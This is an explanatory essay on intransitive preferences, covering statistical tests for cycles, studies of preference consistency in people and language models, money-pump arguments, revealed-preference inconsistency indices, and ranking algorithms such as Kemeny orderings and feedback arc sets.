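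The order in which options are shown can create a cycle even when the agent has no preferences. Suppose a judge always picks the answer it sees first. If it sees A before B, B before C, and C before A, its verdicts form a cycle. If each pair is shown in random order, this happens a quarter of the time. Showing every pair in both orders turns the cycle into three ties. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) similarly requires that two labels for the same option have the same probability of being chosen. Researchers can check this from the probabilities that a language model computes for each possible answer, without asking the same question many times.

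### Errors and changing rankings

Some cycles are just mistakes. Suppose an agent ranks A above B above C, but answers any question wrongly with probability e, independently of its other answers. It produces a cycle if it errs only on A and C, or if it errs on both other pairs but not on that one. The total probability is

e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

An agent that errs 10 percent of the time produces a cycle 9 percent of the time, and one that guesses every answer produces a cycle 25 percent of the time.

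Repeating the questions helps if errors are rare. With an error rate of 10 percent, asking each question nine times and taking the majority answer lowers the rate of cycles from 9 percent to under 0.1 percent. But if the options are so close that the agent errs 45 percent of the time, nine repetitions lower the rate of cycles only from about 25 to 24 percent. Repetition also doesn't correct a mistake the agent makes every time.

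An agent's ranking may also change from one moment to the next. Suppose someone's mood determines whether she ranks three films ABC, BCA or CAB, and each mood is equally likely. Two of her three rankings put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. If she is asked about each pair many times, her most common answers form a cycle, although none of her rankings is circular.

Researchers distinguish these possibilities using several conditions on the probability that the agent picks one option over another. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A also beats C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that, in the same case, A beats C at least as often as the more frequent of those two results. The mixture condition requires that a set of transitive rankings, each with some probability,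 could produce the answers. If this condition holds, the probabilities of the three approvals in a cycle can add up to at most 2, by the same count as for the sixty answers.

| A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum | Weak | Mixture | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.6 | met | met | met |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.9 | met | met | violated |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2 | violated | met | violated |
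| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.1 | violated | violated | violated |

The last row contains the proportions from the table of sixty answers. They violate all three conditions, but ten answers per pair are too few to be sure. An agent in the third row that can change its ranking between any two questions would give at least 21 of 30 answers in the direction of the cycle about 43 percent of the time. The sixty answers therefore don't prove that the agent ever had a circular preference.

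These conditions can also miss real cycles. Suppose a buyer compares the boxes of ornaments by majority half the time and by noticeable differences the other half. Her three approvals form a cycle each time, but the two methods produce cycles in opposite directions, so over time she splits her answers evenly on every pair. She meets all three conditions and looks indifferent. A researcher would have to compare answers she gave on the same occasion to detect her cycles.

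### Evidence from people

Tversky's 1969 study is still the best-known evidence that people can have cyclic preferences. He offered participants a series of gambles, each with a slightly better chance of winning but a slightly smaller prize than the last. Some people repeatedly chose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles and the better chance when comparing gambles far apart, as his rule predicts. However, Tversky had selected people who showed signs of this pattern in a preliminary session, so we can't infer from his results how common such cycles are.

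Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argued that researchers had often used the wrong test. A cycle among someone's majority answers violates weak stochastic transitivity, but as the film example shows, that person might still have a transitive ranking at every moment. They applied the mixture condition instead, both to earlier data and to a new experiment with similar gambles, and found little violation of transitivity. This is good evidence that people's variable answers don't usually reveal circular preferences, but weaker evidence that people have no such preferences, since the mixture condition can miss them.

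In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Michele Garagnani used response times as well as answers. People tend to take longer to choose between options they value almost equally, so quick answers to every question in a cycle are harder to explain as indecision. Their method identified some cycles that noise could not explain, though these were a minority of the cycles it could classify.

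### Language models choosing between outcomes

It is easier to ask a language model thousands of questions than to ask a person. Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They compared only pairs of outcomes that would help them estimate a ranking. For most experiments they asked about each pair ten times in each order, with the usual amount of randomness in the model's answers, and averaged the results. They then drew random sets of three outcomes and calculated how likely the model's preferences were to form a cycle. This probability fell sharply as models became larger and did better on a test of general knowledge, and it was below 1 percent in the largest models.

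This is far below the 25 percent that guessing would produce. In the simple model of errors above, a rate of 1 percent would correspond to a fixed ranking with a mistake in about one answer in a hundred. But random sets of three contain many easy comparisons, such as an asteroid impact against a free kayak, which almost any ranking would place far apart. Most sets therefore give a model little opportunity to contradict itself. Even a low rate can also mean many cycles, since 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million sets of three, and 1 percent of those is more than 200,000.

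Mazeika and colleagues also studied cases where the order of the options affects a model's answer. When they asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever came first. When they raised the amount to $10,000, it picked the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it picked the car in both orders. This suggests that it picked the first option when it was nearly indifferent. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split, and across many models this made a fitted utility function better at predicting other choices. Averaging also removes cycles that depend only on order. The low cycle rates are for averaged answers, so a user who asks only once may see more contradictions.

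Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome: political policies, saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, and saving animals. They showed each sampled pair in both orders and turned off the randomness in the models' answers. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4 percent of the choices they had held back, and the answers passed their checks for transitivity. This supports the earlier finding, but some comparisons were again easy because many outcomes differed in the number of lives saved. With the randomness off, they also could not see how much a model's answers would normally vary.

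The same study shows that a consistent ranking may have little influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman told models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other piece of work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, close to chance, though telling the models to try hard did improve their work. Transitive answers are therefore not enough to show that a model has a goal.

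### Language models as judges

Developers often use one language model to compare the answers of others. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges to compare answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval. They showed each pair of answers in both orders, asked twice in each order and averaged the judge's probabilities. They counted a pair as a tie if the average was between 0.475 and 0.525.

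By this measure, GPT-4-Turbo violated transitivity on 3.98 percent of the instructions when the three models that wrote the answers differed widely in ability, and on 8.45 percent when they were closely matched. GPT-3.5-Turbo violated it on 20 to 23 percent in every group. Many of these violations came from ties rather than cycles, as when a judge ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C. When Xu and colleagues dropped the rule for ties and counted only cycles, GPT-4-Turbo's rate fell to 0.25 percent for the widely separated models and 2.86 percent for the closely matched ones, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell to at most 1.99 percent. GPT-3.5-Turbo had produced so many ties because it often picked an answer because of its position, and averaging the two orders then brought its probabilities close to one half.

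GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts on the closely matched models contained 23 cycles. Only one came from the 217 instructions where changing the order of the answers changed none of its three verdicts. The other 22 came from the 588 instructions where changing the order changed at least one verdict. This suggests that sensitivity to order causes many of the cycles. But order is also most likely to change a verdict when two answers are almost equally good, and such pairs would produce more cycles anyway.

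Attempts to fix this with better instructions had mixed results. When the researchers asked GPT-4-Turbo to reason step by step before answering, order affected fewer verdicts, but the number of cycles rose from 23 to 47. Giving it a checklist of criteria left the number of cycles at 23. *ELSPR* (2025) instead proposes removing non-transitive comparisons from the data used to train judges.

Cycles on single instructions mostly disappear when we average over all the instructions. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo compare 20 models and found no cycle in the overall results. But when they used a single call with the answers in random order, they found a cycle in which Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen. Even without cycles, the ranking depended on which model served as the standard of comparison, and only 20 percent of the models kept the same position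 under every standard.

### One noisy ranking or several?

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* challenges the idea that contradictions in a model's answers are random errors around a single ranking. It tested seven open-weight models on four tasks with 50 items each. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should hit. They saw all 1,225 pairs in each task, in both orders and with four wordings, with random labels for the options.

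The answers violated strong stochastic transitivity more than chance could explain, even within a single wording and order. Some violations involved cycles. When GPT-OSS 20B had to choose whom to sacrifice, it picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

A violation of strong stochastic transitivity rules out a single ranking only if the noise is the same for every option. Suppose a model rates A at 1.5 and B at 1 with very little variation, and C at 0 on average with a standard deviation of 3. It will almost always pick A over B, but will pick A over C only about 69 percent of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity even though the average ratings form a single ranking. Mazeika and colleagues used a statistical model that gives each outcome its own variance in this way. That kind of statistical model can't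 explain a cycle in the long-run majority answers, like the one about the athlete, but that cycle is one example from 19,600 possible sets of three people.

The study's stronger evidence is that several rankings often predicted new comparisons better than one. The researchers held back a fifth of the pairs at a time and compared a mixture of up to five rankings with a standard model that gives each item a single score. The mixture improved predictions most for half-lives and the car dilemmas, and made little or no difference for jokes and cities. The researchers acknowledge that correlated errors could produce similar patterns, and that they have no independent evidence that the models contain these separate rankings.

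Several rankings can also come from conflicting beliefs rather than several sets of values. Cities have a correct order by population, so if two rankings of them contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third out of the 50 cities in two of its inferred rankings and 41st in the most common one. Among sets of three cities that included Denver, 13.8 percent violated strong stochastic transitivity, compared with 5.7 percent overall. The model seems to have had conflicting beliefs about Denver, and asking it more often would not have corrected them.

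These results don't directly contradict the low rates of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found. Strong stochastic transitivity is easier to violate than the absence of cycles, and the seven models were fairly small, with 7 to 35 billion parameters. One of the largest, Gemma 4 31B, needed only one ranking for each task except the jokes.

Other recent studies disagree partly because they measure different things. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) asked six models for numerical judgements about flights, apartments and hotels, such as how much a person would pay for one, and found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. But numbers can conflict without forming a cycle. If a model values one flight at $20 more than a second, the second at $20 more than a third, and the first at only $25 more than the third,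 the amounts don't add up, but the ranking is clear. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) distinguishes models' stated preferences from those revealed by their choices between real tasks, and cites a 2026 study that found only moderate coherence in the revealed preferences. A model may therefore rank described outcomes consistently and still contradict itself when it chooses what to do.

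## What an agent with contradictory approvals stands to lose

In a money pump, an agent pays to go round a cycle of its own approvals. Philosophers use money pumps to argue that such cycles are irrational, and economists also use them to measure how inconsistent a person's purchases are.

### A pump, trade by trade

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) retells the oldest published money-pump example, which dates from 1955 and was credited to Norman Dalkey. A dean has three contracts for a job candidate. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000 a year, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate cares more about rank when the salaries are close, so she prefers A to B and B to C. But she prefers C to A because it pays $1,000 more.

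She starts with A, and the dean charges her $20 for each exchange:

| Trade | She gives up | She receives | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $20 |
| 2 | C | B | $40 |
| 3 | B | A | $60 |

She approved every trade, but she now has her original contract and $60 less. The dean can start again.

This works only if she is willing to pay $20 for each improvement, keeps the same preferences throughout and judges each offer as if it were the last. A single fee at the end would make the same point, and the dean could charge it in anything she cares about, not just money.

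It takes further premises to conclude that her preferences are irrational. Gustafsson's full argument against cycles relies on these:

- If an agent approves X over Y, there is some small fee it would pay to have X instead of Y.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- What it is rational to choose now depends only on the options still within reach.
- The agent predicts its own later choices, and continues to reason well as long as it has made no mistake.
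- The series of offers is possible.
- If certain preferences would force an agent to be irrational in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

### Seeing the trades coming

A candidate who knows the dean's plan can avoid the loss by reasoning backwards. Suppose only the last trade costs money, and let A⁻ be contract A minus the fee. At the third offer, she would swap B for A⁻. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with A⁻, and she prefers C. So she accepts the first offer, refuses the second and keeps C, which she prefers to A.

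Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, answered this objection with a more persistent exploiter. Suppose the dean makes exactly three offers and repeats any offer she refuses. At the last one she will accept whatever he proposes, because each trade on his list is an improvement by her standards. Her earlier choices then work out as follows:

- If she took the first offer and has C, accepting the second leads to B and then A⁻. Refusing it leads to B. She prefers A⁻, so she accepts.
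- If she refused the first offer and still has A, accepting it the second time leads to C and then B. Refusing it again leads to C. She prefers B, so she accepts.
- The first offer is therefore a choice between A⁻ and B, and she accepts it.

She makes all three trades although she saw them coming. But this argument depends on her later choices. If refusing the first offer is a mistake, then someone who has refused it has just reasoned badly and may expect to do so again, so she can't be sure what she will choose later. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) set out to repair this weakness in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*.

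Their own version puts the fee first. The dean offers to let her keep A for a small fee. If she refuses, he offers B for A, and if she refuses that too, he offers C for A. Once she accepts an offer, he makes no more. At the last offer she would take C. At the second she is therefore choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first she is choosing between A⁻ (A minus the fee) and B, so she pays.

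This version doesn't depend on what she would do after a mistake. Suppose refusing the first offer is not a mistake, so she is still reasoning well when she reaches the second. If refusing the second offer were not a mistake either, she would reach the third and take C. But she prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer is a mistake, and she would take B. Since she prefers A⁻ to B, refusing the first offer was a mistake after all.

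The loss can be large. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a longer series of offers that starts with keeping A for $1,000,000.02, and each later offer costs one cent less than the one before. If one cent never changes her preference between two neighbouring contracts in the cycle, then by the same reasoning she pays at once, and the dean never has to make the roughly hundred million remaining offers.

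The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed a different defence, in which an agent avoids any first step that could lead to something it would never pick from the full list. Nobody would pick A⁻ from a list that includes A, so this agent refuses to pay. Gustafsson replies with a lottery that gives the candidate an equal chance of A, B or C. After the draw, the dean will offer to exchange A for C, B for A or C for B, for $2, and she would accept in every case. She can pay $1 before the draw to prevent the offer. If she doesn't, she will have the same chances of the same three contracts with $2 less, so paying $1 is better. She would pick neither result from the full list, which includes the free lottery, but she can't get that because she would accept the dean's later offer.

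The lottery also shows a conflict without a long series of trades. Whichever contract she draws, she would rather pay $2 for the one the dean offers than keep her own. But if she always accepts, she ends up with the same lottery she started with, minus $2.

### Sticking to a plan

The candidate could instead decide at the start to refuse every offer, and then do so. Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. In the upfront pump, she would then keep A and all her money.

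Gustafsson asks how she would carry out the plan. If she still prefers C to A when the last offer comes, she has to act against a preference that already reflects everything she cares about. If adopting the plan changes her preferences so that she no longer wants C, she avoids the loss by giving up her cyclic preferences. If adopting the plan makes it impossible for her to accept the offer, she had the extra option of binding herself in advance. The original problem did not include that option, and someone who added it could also charge her for using it.

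These replies are more convincing as a defence of the argument than as a prediction of loss. A computer program that refuses to complete any losing circuit will keep its money, whether or not its refusals are rational. People may do much the same, since Gustafsson cites evidence that they don't let others pump them repeatedly. But an agent whose approvals form a cycle can't protect itself from loss and still follow all of them. To keep A in the upfront pump, it must turn down C, which it approves over A.

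### When nobody is offering

Few people meet anyone like the dean. An exploiter would have to know the person's preferences, own the right options and make the offers in the right order. Gustafsson accepts all this but thinks it irrelevant, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whom she happens to meet. He adds that his argument isn't meant to show that cycles are likely to have bad effects.

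That makes the argument a poor guide to what a particular agent will lose. For someone who chooses between flats once every few years, the expected loss from a money pump may be close to zero. The expected loss is more serious for a program that makes thousands of trades, if other traders can study its behaviour.

A cycle can waste an agent's time even without an exploiter. Suppose an agent decides by keeping one option in mind and replacing it whenever it thinks of one it approves more. If it considers A, B and C, it will never stop. It could end the loop by treating the three as equally good, and then use the time to look for something better than all of them.

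### Why gaps are harder to exploit

Gaps rule out a utility function just as cycles do, but they make a loss possible without forcing it. The woman in the earlier example can't compare a nursing job with a teaching job, either before or after the school raises its salary offer. If she holds the better-paid teaching offer, her approvals don't rule out exchanging it for the nursing job and then exchanging that for teaching at the original salary. Making both exchanges would leave her with the same teaching job on lower pay.

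But her approvals don't require her to make these exchanges. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing and admits that it is a poor scheme for an exploiter. She may stop after the first exchange, and then the exploiter has only swapped one job for another.

She can also rule out the loss by never choosing an option she approves less than one she has already turned down. She would then stay in nursing after giving up the better-paid teaching job. If her strict approvals are transitive and she can foresee the offers, this policy never makes her act against an approval. Suppose she gives up X to reach a choice between Y and Z. She would not do this if she approved X over both. If she approves X over Y, the policy forbids Y and she has to take Z. Taking Z would go against her approvals only if she approved Y over Z. But then, by transitivity, she would also approve X over Z, so she would not have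 given up X.

The same policy also protects the candidate with the cycle. In the upfront pump, she refuses to pay for A. The policy then forbids B, which she approves of less than A⁻, and C, which she approves of less than B. She keeps A without paying, but she has to turn down C even though she prefers it to A.

Gustafsson objects that such policies let lost options influence present choices. When the woman chooses between nursing and the original teaching job, the better-paid job is no longer available, and he treats it as a sunk cost. He thinks her mistake is the first exchange, because making both exchanges is irrational and the second breaks no rule when considered alone. He also holds that the rationality of a choice can't depend on what the agent does later, so the first exchange is irrational even if she stays in nursing. He uses this requirement of caution in a further argument for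 completeness.

Someone who can remember what she gave up has little reason to accept this. The policy prevents the loss without overriding any of her approvals, whereas Gustafsson would forbid her to take a nursing job that she finds no worse than the one she has. The policy does make her behaviour depend on her past. After the first exchange she acts as if she preferred nursing to the original teaching job, while someone with the same approvals who never had the better-paid offer might take either. (An agent made of several subagents can avoid the loss in a related way, by trading only when all of them agree.)

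This bears on a long dispute among writers on AI safety. Many of them have claimed that "coherence theorems" prove that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk choosing a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than some available alternative in one respect and better in none. They have used this to argue that advanced AI systems will behave like utility maximisers. Critics reply that the theorems usually cited prove no such thing:

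- Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem identifies the preferences that an expected-utility function can represent. It does not mention losses.
- Dutch book theorems do concern sure losses, from sets of bets, but they restrict an agent's beliefs and not its preferences.
- The complete class theorem says that a policy is undominated only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities. But it assumes complete and transitive preferences to begin with.

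The critics are right about the theorems, so the claim has to rest on money-pump arguments, which have premises one can reject. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so someone who resists his case for completeness can resist those too. His argument against cycles does not assume completeness. An agent may therefore be able to protect itself without a utility function, as long as its preferences have gaps but no cycles.

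### Whether a loss is a reason to change

Even a certain loss might not persuade an agent with cyclic preferences that anything is wrong. The candidate who paid $60 prefers A to A with $60 less, so by that preference she is worse off. But according to three of her other preferences, each trade was an improvement. It isn't obvious why she should change her preferences because of the first one and ignore the other three.

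The contradiction seems to spread to other preferences. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. Then $1 and $2 are equally good for him, since each is as good as the apple. A few more such steps make almost everything equally good. If so, he can't call the loss of a dollar bad, and he has no more reason to make his preferences consistent than to make them less so.

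This conclusion assumes transitivity, which the agent lacks. We can infer that $1 and $2 are equally good for him only if his indifference is transitive, but he prefers $2 when he compares them directly. Similarly, the candidate's preferences would have to be transitive for her three improvements to show that A minus $60 is better than A. When she compares those two directly, she clearly prefers A, so she can recognise the loss by her own standards.

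The loss gives her a reason to make her preferences consistent, but no reason to prefer one way of doing so. She could stop preferring C to A and rank the contracts A, B, C. She could stop preferring A to B and rank them B, C, A, or stop preferring B to C and rank them C, A, B. All three rankings stop the pump equally well. She could even stop caring about money, though the dean might then charge her in something else. Other reasons may also outweigh her reason to be consistent. If she expects few offers and would find it hard to give up any of her preferences, she could keep the cycle and accept the occasional fee.

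### Describing the options more finely

Someone who travels from San Jose to San Francisco, then to Berkeley and back to San Jose pays three fares to end up where she started. If she enjoys the journey, nobody has exploited her, because she cares about the trip as well as her location. A list of the cities she visits doesn't include the value she places on the trip.

The candidate can give the same reply. If we distinguish contract A as she first held it from contract A reached by way of B, her choices involve four options. From least to most preferred, these are the original A, C reached from A, B reached from C, and A reached from B. Utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 reproduce this order, so the cycle disappears even though her choices haven't changed.

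We can extend this to any behaviour. If an agent's actions depend in a definite way on what has happened so far, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to every complete history in which the agent acts exactly as it would in fact act, and 0 to all others. The agent is then certain to get 1, whatever happens around it. A machine that only twitches maximises a utility function of this kind, and so does one that hands over its money whenever anybody asks.

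If every option counts as a new one each time the agent meets it, the claim that the agent maximises a utility function no longer predicts anything. Suppose instead that the options stay the same, and that the agent gives a strict answer about every pair of ten options. There are 45 pairs and so 2⁴⁵ possible sets of answers, about 35 trillion. Only 10!, or about 3.6 million, fit a ranking of the ten options. The claim that the agent has such a ranking therefore excludes all but about one in 9.7 million sets of answers, and an observer could easily prove it wrong.

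John Broome's solution, as Gustafsson reports it, was to distinguish two outcomes only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. In Broome's example, someone would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because refusing the mountains would be cowardly. Staying at home instead of visiting Rome is not cowardly, so it is a different outcome from staying at home instead of mountaineering, and his three preferences need not form a cycle.

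Gustafsson adjusts the principle slightly, so that two outcomes count as the same only if rationality requires indifference between them. This allows for outcomes so different that a rational person could not compare them. He also thinks it stops the candidate from escaping the pump by saying that she dislikes "A for a fee when I could have had it for free" more than she dislikes A for a fee. In his view she must be indifferent between these, because they differ only in what she could have had.

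With such a limit the prediction has content again, but consistency is no longer purely formal. Someone has to decide which differences are reasonable to care about, and people may disagree. Many would accept a dislike of cowardice as reasonable, but not a liking for contracts that have passed through the dean's hands. Yet some people resent paying for what they could have had for nothing, and it isn't clear that they are making a mistake.

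Another way to restore content is to require the utility function to be simple, which needs no judgement about which concerns are reasonable. A function that rewards an agent for whatever it does is as complicated as the agent's behaviour, so it is no easier to use than a description of that behaviour. "It wants as much money as possible" is short and rules out a lot of behaviour. But whether capable agents tend to have simple utility functions is a factual question that neither the money pump nor the theorems about utility can settle.

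### Measuring an inconsistency

Economists have measured inconsistency by studying what people buy. A bundle x costs p·x at prices p. A shopper who buys xₖ at prices pₖ reveals that she likes it at least as much as any bundle xₗ that would have cost no more, and that she strictly prefers it to any that would have cost less. She is inconsistent if these comparisons form a cycle with at least one strict preference.

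Sydney Afriat's efficiency index measures how much of her budget we would have to ignore to make the inconsistency disappear. For a number e between 0 and 1, we count the comparison between xₖ and xₗ only if

e(pₖ·xₖ) ≥ pₖ·xₗ.

As e falls, fewer comparisons count. The index is the upper limit of the values of e at which no inconsistency remains, so a consistent shopper scores 1.

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, proposed to measure instead how much a trader could extract. The trader buys each bundle when it is cheap and sells it to the shopper when she wants it. For a cycle of n purchases, the money pump index is his profit as a share of what she spent:

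[p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₃) + … + pₙ·(xₙ − x₁)] / [p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂ + … + pₙ·xₙ].

The shopper with the three bundles X, Y and Z spent 22 on each occasion, when the next bundle in her cycle would have cost 13. The trader makes 9 each time, so the shopper's money pump index is 27/66, or about 41 percent. Afriat's index is 13/22, or about 0.59, so making her choices consistent means ignoring the same 41 percent of her budget.

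The two agree here because every step in the cycle is equally large. Afriat's index depends on the weakest step, since breaking one step is enough to break a cycle, while the money pump index adds up all of them. Echenique and colleagues construct a case where the two differ. With one choice of numbers, a shopper spends 10 cents, 10 cents and $1 on three occasions, when the next bundle in the cycle would have cost 10 cents, 10 cents and 1 cent. Ignoring the tiniest fraction of her budget breaks the first two steps, so Afriat's index is 1, the same as for a perfectly consistent shopper. But a trader could make 99 cents from purchases of $1.20, which gives a money pump index of 82.5 percent.

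A trader can sometimes make this kind of profit from a consumer whose choices are consistent. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) describes a consumer who buys one unit each of two goods when both cost $1, and two of each when both cost $2. Suppose that each time, a trader sold her the bundle she chose and bought the bundle she chose the other time, at the same prices. The trader would lose $2 the first time and make $4 the second, for a profit of $2. But she may be buying festive food at the time of year when she wants it, and an ordinary utility function explains both purchases. The paper therefore also studies a stricter pump, in which the trader may not lose money in any round. This pump works on a consumer exactly when no utility function explains her purchases.

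They also prove that the most a trader could extract, with or without this restriction, equals a corresponding measure of the consumer's own waste. In the simplest case, she would have saved exactly the trader's profit if she had bought the same bundles on different occasions. So the index measures real waste even if no trader exists.

Echenique and colleagues applied both indices to the food purchases of 494 American households over two years, grouped into 26 four-week periods. They found inconsistencies in 396 households, or 80 percent, but most of the inconsistencies were small. The average money pump index was about 6 percent, or $12.80 on an average monthly food bill of $213, and under Afriat's index only 2 to 3 percent of the budget had to be ignored. A typical household had two or three inconsistencies. Because 26 periods allow more than 10²⁵ possible cycles, the researchers checked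 only cycles of up to four purchases. The correlation between the two measures fell from 0.78 for cycles of two to 0.52 for cycles of four, as one would expect if longer cycles have more unequal steps.

Even these small figures may overstate the households' inconsistency, because the researchers used shelf prices and some shoppers paid less with coupons. The researchers could not rule out price errors of this size as the explanation for any of the inconsistencies. Their test tends to miss real inconsistencies, but they had to assume errors only a fifth as large before it ruled out this explanation in even 5 percent of the cases.

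Both indices need prices, which a table of approvals doesn't have. The margins in the sixty answers can't serve as prices, because they don't measure how much the agent would pay to act on an approval.

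## Conversion by reversing as few approvals as possible

A table of approvals has no prices, but we can still measure its inconsistency by counting how many approvals a ranking would have to contradict. We could also convert the table into a utility function by finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest approvals and giving its options descending numbers.

A Slater ordering, named after Patrick Slater, reverses as few approvals as possible. A Kemeny ordering, named after the mathematician John Kemeny, minimises the total margin of the approvals it reverses, so reversing a narrow verdict adds less to that total than reversing a unanimous one.

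### The example by count and by margin

In the table of sixty answers, the agent always approved A, B and C over D. Every good ranking therefore puts D last, which leaves six to compare:

| Ranking | Approvals reversed | Count | Total margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | C over A | 1 | 2 |
| C, A, B, D | B over C | 1 | 4 |
| B, C, A, D | A over B | 1 | 6 |
| A, C, B, D | B over C, C over A | 2 | 6 |
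| B, A, C, D | A over B, C over A | 2 | 8 |
| C, B, A, D | A over B, B over C | 2 | 10 |

The first three rankings tie on the number of approvals reversed. The smallest change by margin is to reverse the approval of C over A, which gives the ranking A, B, C, D. The ordinal utilities 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking.

The Kemeny ordering also contradicts the fewest individual answers. *Approximation Schemes for the Betweenness Problem in Tournaments and Related Ranking Problems* (2009) writes the cost of a ranking σ as

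C(σ) = Σ w(u, v), summed over all pairs with σ(u) > σ(v).

Here σ(u) is the position of u from the top, and w(u, v) can be the number of times the agent approved u over v. The best ranking is A, B, C, D, which contradicts 2 answers about A and B, 3 about B and C, and 6 about C and A, or 11 in all. The next best is C, A, B, D, which contradicts 13.

Slater and Kemeny orderings can differ widely. Suppose another agent approves A over B, B over C, B over D and C over D, each with a margin of 10, but also approves C over A and D over A, each with a margin of 2. Reversing A over B is enough to break every cycle, so the Slater ordering is B, C, D, A. The Kemeny ordering instead reverses the two approvals with margins of 2, which total 4, and gives A, B, C, D, moving A from last place to first.

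Using margins makes sense if a narrow result is more likely to be a mistake. But margins also depend on how often we ask each question. If we asked the first agent about C and A forty times and it still chose C 60 percent of the time, the margin would be 8 instead of 2. B over C would then have the smallest margin, and reversing it would put C first. We can avoid this by asking about every pair equally often or by dividing each margin by the number of answers for that pair.

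### Breaking every cycle

We can also look for the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle in the graph, known as a minimum feedback arc set. *Faster FAST(Feedback Arc Set in Tournaments)* (2009) points out that this is equivalent to finding the ranking with the fewest arrows that point backwards, from a lower option to a higher one. The argument has two parts:

- If we remove the backward arrows from any ranking, all the others point down it, so no path can return to its start. The backward arrows therefore form a set that breaks every cycle.
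- If we remove any set of arrows that breaks every cycle, we can rank the options so that all the remaining arrows point downwards. This ranking reverses no approvals outside the set.

The size of the smallest such set therefore equals the minimum number of reversals. The same argument works if we add up margins instead of counting arrows.

We can also use cycles to prove that a ranking is the best possible. Every ranking must reverse at least one approval in each cycle, so if a table contains five cycles that share no arrows, any ranking needs at least five reversals. With margins, we can count the same cycle more than once, as long as we don't use any arrow more times than its margin. In the example, we can count the cycle of A, B and C twice before we use up the margin of C over A. Every ranking must therefore reverse margins that total at least 2, and the margins reversed by A, B, C,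 D total exactly 2.

This proof isn't always available, because in some tables even the best ranking reverses more approvals than the number of cycles we can count. Song, Yang and Zang (2026), in *Tournament Ranking*, study the graphs in which the two numbers are equal whatever the margins. They give fast algorithms for finding both the best ranking and the cycles that prove it is the best.

### Two algorithms with the same answers

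Repairing one preference at a time may not remove a contradiction. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* quotes an example by Katja Grace, in which an agent prefers apples to bananas, finds bananas and oranges equally good, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. If the agent decides that oranges are only as good as pears, its preferences still form a cycle.

The essay, written under the name niplav, therefore compares whole rankings. Its two algorithms accept any graph, including one with gaps and indifferences, and return strict rankings.

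The algorithm EGEDmin represents every ranking as a graph, with an arrow from each option to every option below it. For each ranking, it counts how many arrows it must add to or delete from the agent's graph to make the two graphs match. Reversing a strict approval takes two edits, filling a gap takes one addition, and breaking an indifference takes one deletion. EGEDmin returns all the rankings that need the fewest edits.

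The other algorithm, stepwise, finds every minimum feedback arc set, treating an indifference as a cycle of two arrows. It removes each set in turn and lists all the rankings that agree with the remaining arrows. It builds each ranking from the top down, the same way we numbered the options of a relation without cycles.

The algorithms always return the same rankings. Suppose the agent's graph has n options and m arrows, leaving out any from an option to itself. A ranking has n(n−1)/2 arrows. If we delete r of the agent's arrows, we keep m − r and must add the rest, so the total number of edits is

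r + n(n−1)/2 − (m − r) = 2r + n(n−1)/2 − m.

Only r depends on the ranking, so EGEDmin deletes as few arrows as possible. A ranking has no cycles, so deleting these arrows must break every cycle. They therefore form a minimum feedback arc set. The ranking agrees with all the other arrows, so stepwise lists it too. Conversely, every ranking that stepwise lists also requires deleting as few arrows as possible, so EGEDmin returns it.

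### How hard the search is

EGEDmin soon becomes impractical as the number of options grows, since ten options have about 3.6 million rankings and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. The essay cites a proof by Hudry (2010) that finding a Slater ordering is NP-hard, even when the agent gives a strict verdict on every pair. If an algorithm could always find one in time that grew no faster than a fixed power of the number of options, we could also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method in decades of trying. Most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists.

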